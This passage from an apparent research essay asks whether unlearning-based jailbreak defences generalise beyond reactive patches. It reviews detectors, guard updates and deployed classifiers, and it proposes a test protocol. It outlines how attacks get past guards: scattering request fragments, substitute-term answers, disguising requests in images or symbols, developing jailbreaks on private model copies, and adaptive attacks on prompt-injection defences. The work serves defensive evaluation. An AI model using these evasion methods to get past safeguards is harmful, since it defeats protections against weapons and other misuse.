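The decay was mild. In the final month, the detector trained on the first month still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks. The way Piet and colleagues built the dataset probably explains part of this. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 prompts, which they sampled according to votes on the website and combined with different harmful requests. Many of the attacks that look new in a later week are therefore old prompts with new requests, and the results reflect changes in popularity as well as invention.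 They also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it.

A separate test used GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. The detector that was retrained weekly caught 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Both attacks date from 2023, the same year as the training data, so the detector failed because it had not been trained on these families of attack, rather than because it was out of date.

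The best argument that unlearning is more than a patch is that it can work against attacks left out of training. Safe Unlearning, also trained without GCG, reduced that attack's success on Llama to 4%. This result isn't directly comparable with that of Piet and colleagues' detector, because one measures harmful answers and the other measures detection. But the difference makes sense, because the detector reads only the prompt, while Safe Unlearning acts on the answer, which is harder to disguise. A guard that reads answers could have the same advantage without any unlearning.

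Piet and colleagues' other method, active monitoring, looks for jailbreaks by their effects:

1. A moderation tool checks whether the model's answer to a user is harmful. If it isn't, the process stops.
2. A language model separates the harmful request in the prompt from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the surrounding text and sends the results to a model.
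4. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a 1% false-alarm rate. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks but much better on unfamiliar ones, catching 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. Human analysts could use it to find new attacks and add them to the detector's training data. But it can recognise a jailbreak only after the model has given a harmful answer, so the first user to succeed may already have the information they wanted.

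### Patches in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent version of this approach at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company. Staff confirm that something harmful has got past the company's guard and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training texts, half of them harmless, and check them. The system keeps the texts that are difficult for the current guard, along with some easier ones, and trains a new guard on everything kept so far.

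Ming and colleagues followed a 1.7-billion-parameter guard through six such updates between April and June 2026. Three updates dealt with new jailbreak techniques and three with harmful subjects the guard hadn't covered. The table lists the guard's F1 score on each threat, in the order of the updates. The score is out of 100, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower it.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after its own update |
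|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests disguised in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five updates for other threats, including two for other jailbreak techniques, raised the score on symbol-disguised requests by about 11 points. The update for symbol disguise then added another 28. In this product, updates generalised well to attacks of the same type but poorly to other types.

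Ming and colleagues also tested generalisation within a type of attack on three sets of attacks that they reproduced from research papers and didn't use for training. The final guard scored between 92 and 97 on these. The results are less impressive for two of the sets, because Qwen3Guard-8B, an open guard that went through none of these updates, scored 91.4 on the symbolic attack and 96.9 on the role-play attack. The updates were therefore partly bringing Sangfor's guard up to the level of its competitors. However, Qwen3Guard-8B scored only 77.6 on the company's own examples of symbolic attacks.

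Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for Sangfor's manual process. This time is counted from when staff begin to confirm the attack, so it excludes any time the attack went unnoticed. Sangfor reports that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. It failed twice on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models generating the examples were also weak in that language. Sangfor was testing its own product, and the tests covered only single requests and single exchanges.

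Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard's method, which updates a guard when a prompt looks unusual. The two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so they never triggered an update. Safe Unlearning had similar trouble with harmful answers that looked ordinary.

### Are new attacks made of old parts?

How well these defences work against the next attack depends on how new that attack is. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) examines whether jailbreaks published after a cutoff date mostly recombine techniques from before it. Ming and colleagues observe that many new techniques disguise a familiar harmful aim in an unfamiliar form. This is consistent with recombination but doesn't establish it, because the disguise itself may not be made of earlier techniques.

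If most new attacks recombine known techniques, reactive defences could also stop some attacks nobody has seen yet. A developer could keep a library of known techniques, generate combinations of them and train the model against those before attackers try them. Blocking each technique separately might not be enough, because combinations may still work. The number of combinations also grows quickly. With 30 techniques there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, before counting differences in order and wording.

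Recombination would also make it harder to show that an unlearning defence is proactive. If the defence blocks an attack published after its release, the attack may only combine older techniques that the developers had already used to tune the defence. This matters more for methods like JPU, which trains on jailbreaks, than for Safe Unlearning. To tell whether an attack belongs to a new family, researchers would have to examine how it works, not just when it was published.

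Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They judged two models similar if both represented the same harmless prompts as close neighbours. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it would work on a very similar model, but only sometimes a good guide for a less similar one.

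Angell and colleagues then made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers, using only harmless questions. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. After this training, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator were more likely to work on the model it had copied.

An attacker could get around a reactive defence by developing a jailbreak on a private copy of the model. The provider would not see the failed attempts that might have warned it, and might first see the attack in its finished form. But a jailbreak found on one model can also give the developers of similar models an early warning.

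Angell and colleagues didn't test unlearning, so it is less clear what their result means for it. An unlearned model should still be very similar to the original by their measure, because the measure uses harmless prompts and unlearning tries not to change how the model handles them. That similarity doesn't imply that old jailbreaks would still work on the unlearned model. In these comparisons, they measured transfer by which jailbreaks succeed, not how many, so the ranking of jailbreaks could be the same for two models even if one blocked nearly all of them.

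Angell and colleagues conclude that safeguards trained into a model's weights have a flaw that strengthening them can't fix, and they recommend external classifiers that developers can upgrade separately. The recommendation is sensible, but the conclusion is broader than their experiments support. They tested models with ordinary safety training, but none whose developers had tried to remove knowledge.

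### Safeguards on deployed models

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one such upgrade at Anthropic, the company behind Claude. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers without seeing the prompts. The paper reports two classes of attack that got past it. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a long harmless text. In the other, the model answers in substitute terms that can be understood only with the prompt.

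Anthropic responded to the two attacks with a new classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. The first version was the old prompt classifier, reused without special training. Although the change was a reaction to the two attacks, the developers didn't fit it to examples of them. It could plausibly help against other attacks that depend on separating a question from its answer.

Anthropic then paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against the old system and one in about 198,000 attempts against the final one. Nobody found a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight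 questions. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the final system flagged 0.05% of requests.

The improvement is less certain than it looks from the rates, because the counts are so small. If the two systems were equally easy to break on each attempt, and attempts were independent, there would be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final system. The paid attackers also found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question, in an intermediate version, but experts outside that programme later found some using automated tools and a lot of effort.

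*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's document about its GPT-6 Astra model, lists several safeguards that work together: trained refusals, classifiers, detection after the event and the disruption of threats. For an earlier model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI improved coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated attacks had found. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also mentions "jailbreak testing and remediation", which means finding jailbreaks and then defending against them.

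Some of OpenAI's work is more general than patching individual attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to new training techniques. It has also worked on safeguards that consider several conversations together. These could help against mosaic prompts, which split a harmful task across separate conversations.

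Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report lists real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response among its measures against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards report from May 2025 lists the same six measures and warns that the effectiveness of the company's safeguards may change over time.

Neither company's list names unlearning. This is weak evidence that they don't use it, because OpenAI's new training techniques could include almost anything, and Anthropic's list also omits pretraining filtering, which the company has mentioned elsewhere. But the safeguards both companies name rely heavily on classifiers, monitoring and updates.

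Such safeguards suit a company that runs its own model and can see how people use it. Even then, Peng and colleagues warn, rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It works better if misuse takes many exchanges, or if people first try a new jailbreak on minor requests, which gives the developer time to notice. If a model's weights are public, the developer may never see the attack. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the guard and ignore later updates, so the only protection they can't simply leave out is what the developer built into the weights before release.

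## Tests that would tell a proactive defence from a patch

To compare unlearning fairly with patching, researchers need attacks that neither defence has seen. Zhang and colleagues held out harmful questions, Deeb and Roger held out facts, and Piet and colleagues ordered jailbreaks by date, but none of these experiments compared an unlearned model with a patched one. The following protocol combines their methods and adds that comparison.

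### A protocol in seven steps

1. **Freeze the defence.** The developers fix the weights, any filters and every setting, and record the date. They also list every attack they used to build the defence or choose its settings. All of these count as seen.

2. **Hold out each kind of novelty separately.** The testers reserve some harmful questions, some whole attack families, some attacks that appear after the freeze, and some routes other than a reworded prompt, such as fine-tuning. They first change one thing at a time, pairing new questions with seen attacks and new attacks with seen questions, so that they can tell what caused a failure. They then combine the changes, as a real attacker would.

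3. **Run control arms on the same data.** An arm is one version of the model in a controlled comparison. The undefended arm gets only the harmless fine-tuning, and shows which attacks worked to begin with. The refusal-trained arm learns to refuse the questions in the forget set. The patched arm also trains on examples of the seen attack families. The filtered arm never saw the harmful material, and stands for perfect removal. For dangerous biology, testers can use the models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

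4. **Let an attacker adapt within a fixed budget.** For each arm, an attacker who knows how the defence works searches afresh for prompts that beat it. Every arm faces the same number of queries and the same amount of computing.

5. **Run a recovery test.** The testers fine-tune each arm on some of the unlearned facts, or on harmless text, and then ask about other unlearned facts. Barez and colleagues also want forgotten knowledge to stay forgotten during extended interactions, so the testers should try long conversations as well as single prompts.

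6. **Measure over-refusal and lost ability.** The testers ask harmless questions that sound dangerous, harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, and general knowledge questions. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly in step 4.

7. **Fix the decision rule beforehand.** Before anyone runs an attack, the testers write down which judge will score the answers, how they will combine the scores, and which results will count for each side.

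The patched arm is the most important control for deciding whether unlearning is more than a patch, because a good patch, such as Peng and colleagues' guard, also blocks some unseen prompts. The unlearned arm has to beat the patched arm on jailbreak families that neither arm was trained on.

### How much of the protection carries over

The testers need a measure that doesn't depend on how well each attack worked in the first place. The relative reduction is the share of successful attacks that a defence stops:

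$$R=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}.$$

"Before" refers to the undefended arm and "after" to the defended one. The transfer ratio compares the relative reduction on unseen material with the relative reduction on seen material:

$$T=\frac{R_{\text{unseen}}}{R_{\text{seen}}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the defence works equally well on both. A ratio near 0 means almost none of its protection carries over, as one would expect of a narrow patch.

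Zhang and colleagues report enough data to calculate the transfer ratio for Mistral. On the training questions, refusal training lowered the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks from 73.2% to 23.2%, a relative reduction of 0.68. On new questions it lowered the rate from 74.2% to 27.3%, a relative reduction of 0.63. Dividing the second reduction by the first gives a transfer ratio of 0.93. Safe Unlearning lowered the same two rates to 1.5% and 1.7%, which gives a ratio of 1.00.

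Safe Unlearning blocked far more attacks than refusal training, but both kept nearly all of their protection when the questions changed. A developer who tested only new questions would therefore see little difference in how much protection each method kept, and could call refusal training proactive.

Refusal training and Safe Unlearning differ clearly when the attack changes. Both were trained on plain questions without any jailbreaks, so every jailbreak family is a new attack. On the training questions, refusal training lowered the success rate of plain requests from 63% to 25% (a relative reduction of 0.60), but lowered AutoDAN's only from 95% to 75% (0.21). Its transfer ratio, the second reduction divided by the first, is 0.35. Safe Unlearning lowered the two rates to 0% and 1%, for a ratio of 0.99.

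The table gives the transfer ratio from plain questions to each kind of attack for four of the methods Zhang and colleagues tried on Mistral.

| New attack | Refusal training | RMU | Circuit breakers | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| GCG | 0.02 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
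| Prefilling | 0.17 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Refusal training generalizes to hand-written jailbreaks but to few other attacks. The three methods that act on harmful answers generalize to most attacks, but all three are weakest against PAIR. The ratio doesn't show why a method generalizes, because circuit breakers, which leave the knowledge in the weights, score about as well on it as Safe Unlearning.

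The ratio can also mislead when a defence barely works. On Llama, refusal training cut the success of hand-written jailbreaks by 14% on the training questions and 20% on new ones. Its transfer ratio is therefore 1.39, higher than Safe Unlearning's 0.99, although more than half of the jailbreaks still got through. Refusal training also raised GCG's success rate against Llama on the training questions from 55% to 72%, so the ratio for that attack is negative and meaningless. Testers should require a minimum reduction on seen attacks before they calculate the ratio, and should report the success rates next to it.

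### Families are the sample

Suppose that a defence blocks 100 prompts from each of six attack families. For predicting how the defence will do against a seventh family, these results are much closer to six observations than to 600, because the prompts in a family all get round safety training in the same way. If the defence stops one of them, it will probably stop most of the others.

Let $p$ be the share of all attack families that would get through, where a family counts as blocked if its success rate stays below a limit chosen beforehand, such as 5%. If the testers draw $n$ families at random, the chance that the defence blocks all of them is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

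$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a defence blocks all six new jailbreak families it is tested on, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of new families that would get through is 39%. If one of the six gets through, the bound rises to 58%. To bring the bound down to 5%, the testers need 59 families with no failures, or 93 if they allow one.

More prompts per family hardly help. The standard formula for clustered samples gives an effective sample size of

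$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n_{\text{prompts}}}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 600 prompts in six families and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is about 12. *evalci* (2026), which describes statistical software for evaluating language models, cites a finding that properly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. That finding concerns repeated answers to the same question, but it gives an idea of the scale. Tripling the standard error makes a sample worth a ninth of its apparent size.

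The usual margin-of-error formula makes the problem worse because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points, and no one has that many attack families.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for prompt leakage, in which an attacker tries to extract a model's hidden instructions. It leaves out one attack family at a time and reports that the detector caught 99.98% of the attacks in the missing families. This is weaker evidence than the roughly 1,000 attacks per round would suggest, because there were only four families. Success on four out of four gives an upper bound of 53% on the share of other families that the detector would miss. The result is still better evidence than a random split of the prompts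 would have been, because the detector hadn't trained on the families it was tested on.

#### Counting the families honestly

Published comparisons of jailbreak defences usually cover far fewer than 59 attacks. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three earlier comparisons, which used 9, 19 and 9 attacks. If a defence had blocked all 19 attacks in the largest comparison, and each attack belonged to a different family, the bound would still be 15%.

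A set of jailbreaks often contains fewer families than its size suggests. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, many from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards, but 19 of them rely on ciphers. If a tester split these at random into training and test sets, ciphers would almost certainly appear in both, and the defence would be tested on supposedly unseen attacks after training on closely related ones.

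*Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve attack families, by its own count. Three of them use the same persuasion method with different models writing the prompts, two have a language model refine the prompt after each failure, and two search for suffixes. Merging each of these groups leaves eight families, which raises the bound after a perfect score from 22% to 31%. The same team noticed that one published set of attacks repeated a single harmful request with different suffixes, and rebuilt it with 850 different requests. Without that correction, the set would barely have tested how a detector handles new requests.

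The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers a better basis for splitting because it groups attacks by how they get past a model's safeguards. It has eight categories and aims to include at least one attack from each. Its organisers keep the attacks secret, which makes it hard for a developer to tune a defence to them but also stops outsiders from checking whether any resemble attacks the developer trained on. The organisers could check this themselves if developers gave them the list from step 1.

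There may be too few public attack families to establish a 5% bound, but comparing two defences takes fewer. If the unlearned and patched models were equally good, the chance that the unlearned model would do better on all six held-out families would be $(1/2)^6$, or 1.6%. Six families can therefore show that unlearning generalises better than a patch, but not that either is safe. A single family that reliably gets through would also refute a general claim about unseen prompts like SafeLLM's.

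### Attackers don't draw at random

All of these bounds hold only if the next attack comes from the same population as the tested ones. Real attackers look for whatever gets past the defence they face. Even if the defence blocked all 59 of 59 attack families, the result would only show how it handles attacks designed for other targets.

A defence can do well in its developers' tests and still fail against attacks tuned to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned attacks to each of 12 published defences, including circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted familiar methods, such as gradient search, reinforcement learning and human trial and error, and didn't need to invent a new family of attack.

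Two of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for somebody else. Against a fixed set of attacks, the success rate was as low as 1%, but an adaptive search raised it above 95% for both. A contest with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. A third defence was a protective prompt optimised using examples of jailbreaks, and attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it 98% of the time.

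Nasr and colleagues object to limiting an attacker's computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim that forgetting is irreversible. But a comparison between arms needs the same computing budget for each, because otherwise the arm that the testers attack hardest will look weakest. A sensible compromise is to set a large budget and report how the attack success rate changes as the testers use more of it. If the rate is still climbing when the budget runs out, the test hasn't shown that the defence holds.

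It is hard to set equal budgets for different kinds of attack. Standard GCG makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to optimise one short suffix, whereas other methods use a few dozen. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a genetic search made a median of 720 attempts per request, while an attack in which a language model writes the prompts made 24.

A guard model let through 3% of the attacks from a genetic search and 19% of those from a second method, even though the second method had a much smaller budget. A prompt reminding the model to refuse let through 75% of the genetic attacks and 7% of the others. Which defence looked better depended on the attack used, so the adaptive step needs at least one attacker of each type, including people.

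### Withstanding altered attacks is a different ability

When new attacks are scarce, testers can make some by altering old ones. Developers of several defences train on variations of known jailbreaks, and if success on further variations predicted success on new families, altered attacks could stand in for new ones in tests. Nobody seems to have tested this properly for unlearning, but Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested it for software that detects attacks on computer networks.

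Zaro tests altered attacks and some truly unseen attack types. The unseen types were originally included only to check that altered attacks behaved like them and could substitute for new attacks. The altered attacks behaved differently, and that difference became the subject of the paper.

The study used about 1.7 million deduplicated records of network traffic and six types of attack. Zaro trained four detectors and set each to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary traffic. In the first test, an attacker altered known attacks to evade detection. The attacker could change only 42 features that could be influenced in a real attack, and could at most roughly double the value of a typical one. The score was the lowest detection rate across the evasion methods tried. In the second test, Zaro retrained each detector without one attack type and tested it on that type, repeating this for all six.

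| Detector | Known attacks, altered (worst case) | Attack types left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The first two detectors combine many decision trees, and the others are neural networks. The gap was clearest for the 1D-CNN, which caught at least 90.9% of altered attacks but only 25.8% of attacks of an unseen type. An exact search proved that practically no alteration within the limits could have evaded the tree-based detectors, so the altered attacks used against them weren't just too weak. The gap also appeared on a second dataset, where it ranged from about 16 to 68 percentage points.

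Resistance to altered attacks didn't reliably show which detectors would catch unseen ones either. The random forest and XGBoost scored the same on altered attacks, but XGBoost caught only about half as many unseen attacks as the random forest.

Detection rates for individual attack types differed widely from the averages. The 1D-CNN caught every distributed denial-of-service attack when it hadn't trained on them, probably because they resemble ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which were still in the training data. It caught none of the attempts to guess passwords by brute force. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans in two training runs and about a quarter in the other three, although the runs differed only in their random sampling and starting conditions. A tester should therefore repeat the unlearning several times with different data splits before judging the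 method.

Network detectors learn what attacks look like, while Safe Unlearning trains a model on answers and uses no jailbreaks. A guard, or a defence such as JPU that trains on jailbreaks, is more like a network detector. So we can't conclude from the study that unlearning will fail on new families, but it does show that a tester can't replace the family test in step 2 with reworded versions of old prompts.

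Zaro's fixed false-alarm rate is also worth copying. A common alternative, AUROC, is the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random piece of ordinary traffic. XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 for unseen port scans but caught only 10% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. Tests on language models could likewise compare arms that refuse equally many harmless questions. If Safe Unlearning had refused as few harmless questions as circuit breakers did on Llama, it might have blocked fewer attacks.

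### A time split that measured something else

A developer can't have trained on an attack that didn't exist yet, so splitting attacks by date seems to avoid arguments about what counts as a family, but attacks from different periods can also differ in other ways. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had this problem and, unusually, included a control that revealed it.

One research team studied models that accept images as well as text. Most guards for these models read only text, so an attacker can get past them by putting the harmful request in a picture. The team built a tool that transcribes images and decodes disguised requests before the guard reads them. They finished the tool on 31 May 2026, when their test suite had seven attacks, and added four more attacks on 16 July. They then tested five guards on each of two models, for a total of ten guard-model pairs.

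The tool produced no statistically reliable improvement for any of the ten pairs on the seven earlier attacks combined, but it produced an improvement for eight of them on the four later attacks. At face value, the defence worked better on attacks that played no part in its design.

But all four later attacks put the request in an image, while five of the seven earlier ones used text. Transcription helps a guard that can't see images and does little for one that can already read the text. When the researchers looked separately at the two earlier attacks that used images, they found an improvement for eight of ten pairs there as well. The difference came from the type of attack rather than its date.

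The same kind of confusion could make a good defence look bad. If later attacks are stronger, a frozen defence will seem to decay even if its protection against each type of attack hasn't changed. Testers can guard against both errors by matching each later attack with an earlier one that works similarly, and by running both on the undefended arm.

A "later" attack can be new to the field or only new to the tool being tested. *Blind, Not Weak* took its four attacks from existing research, or modelled them on it, so they were new only to the tool. This makes its test weaker than one with attacks invented after the freeze. The stronger test is already possible for Safe Unlearning. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) gives dates for 32 jailbreak methods from November 2022 to November 2024, and seven of them are later than July 2024, when the first version of the Safe Unlearning paper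 appeared. If the original model blocked all seven, and each was a separate family, the upper bound would be 35%.

The study also repeated its whole experiment with 100 new harmful requests. None of the 32 comparisons with the original requests showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Like Zhang and colleagues' transfer ratios on Mistral, this result shows that new requests are a mild test when the attacks stay the same.

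#### Scoring the attacker's best choice

The usual average over attacks makes a defence look better than it is. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so *Blind, Not Weak* counts a request as broken if any attack in the suite breaks it:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}}=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\max_{a\in A}s_a(b).$$

Here $B$ is the set of harmful requests, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $s_a(b)$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $b$ and 0 otherwise. With the best single guard, the average attack succeeded less than about a fifth of the time, but for 66% of requests on one model and 82% on the other, at least one attack succeeded. These shares were about four times the average success rate because different attacks broke different requests.

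A single attack can dominate this measure. One of the eleven attacks rewrites a request as a program for the model to complete. When the researchers left it out, the number of pairs for which their tool gave a reliable improvement rose from none to nine. A tester should therefore report the score with each attack family removed in turn.

### Writing the decision rule

The rule has to specify the judge because one judge can accept an answer as a successful jailbreak when another rejects it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points this out in its comparison of six widely used judges. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an answer as successful only if it is complete and reflects a correct understanding of the harmful request. By that standard, HarmBench's judging method was right 79.7% of the time, and nearly half of the answers it labelled successful were not.

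Errors like these matter most when a defence works well, because false alarms can then make up much of the remaining attack success rate. They can also vary with the type of attack. *Blind, Not Weak* found that the HarmBench classifier, which Zhang and colleagues used, cut off 15 of 100 sampled answers because they were too long, and a fifth of the answers to the programming attack. Testers should hand-check a sample of answers from every attack family and every arm.

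The table sets out what would count for each side.

| Test | Counts for a proactive defence | Counts for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attack families | The unlearned arm blocks them nearly as well as seen ones, and better than the patched arm does | It blocks mainly seen families, or does no better than the patched arm |
| Adding examples of a held-out family afterwards | Little further improvement | A large further improvement |
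| Adaptive attacker | Success levels off at a low rate as the budget grows | Success climbs towards the undefended rate |
| Recovery | The model relearns about as slowly as the filtered arm | It relearns about as fast as the refusal-trained arm |

The second test has to come last because it breaks the freeze. It directly measures how much of the protection depends on having seen the attack. In a similar test of JPU with AutoDAN-Turbo, about 72% of the eventual reduction was present before JPU was trained on that family of attacks.

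The thresholds are a matter of judgement. Suppose the rule requires a relative reduction of at least 0.8 on plain questions, a transfer ratio of at least 0.9 for every new family, and a rise in over-refusal of at most 5 percentage points. On Zhang and colleagues' figures for the training questions, Safe Unlearning fails on both models because its transfer ratio for PAIR is 0.77 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Llama it also fails on over-refusal, which rose by 25.6 points. If the rule required a ratio of only 0.75, Safe Unlearning would pass on Mistral. Anyone choosing between 0.75 and 0.9 today already knows which side each threshold favours, so only a rule that testers publish before a new experiment could settle the matter.

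Attacks that also work on the filtered arm should not count as evidence for either a proactive defence or a patch. Examples are prompts that supply the missing facts or ask for a persuasive hateful essay.

The rule should also count a defence as proactive against the held-out families if it blocks them but fails the recovery test. The strength of any claim that it will stop other families depends on how many families the testers tried and how hard the adaptive attackers worked.
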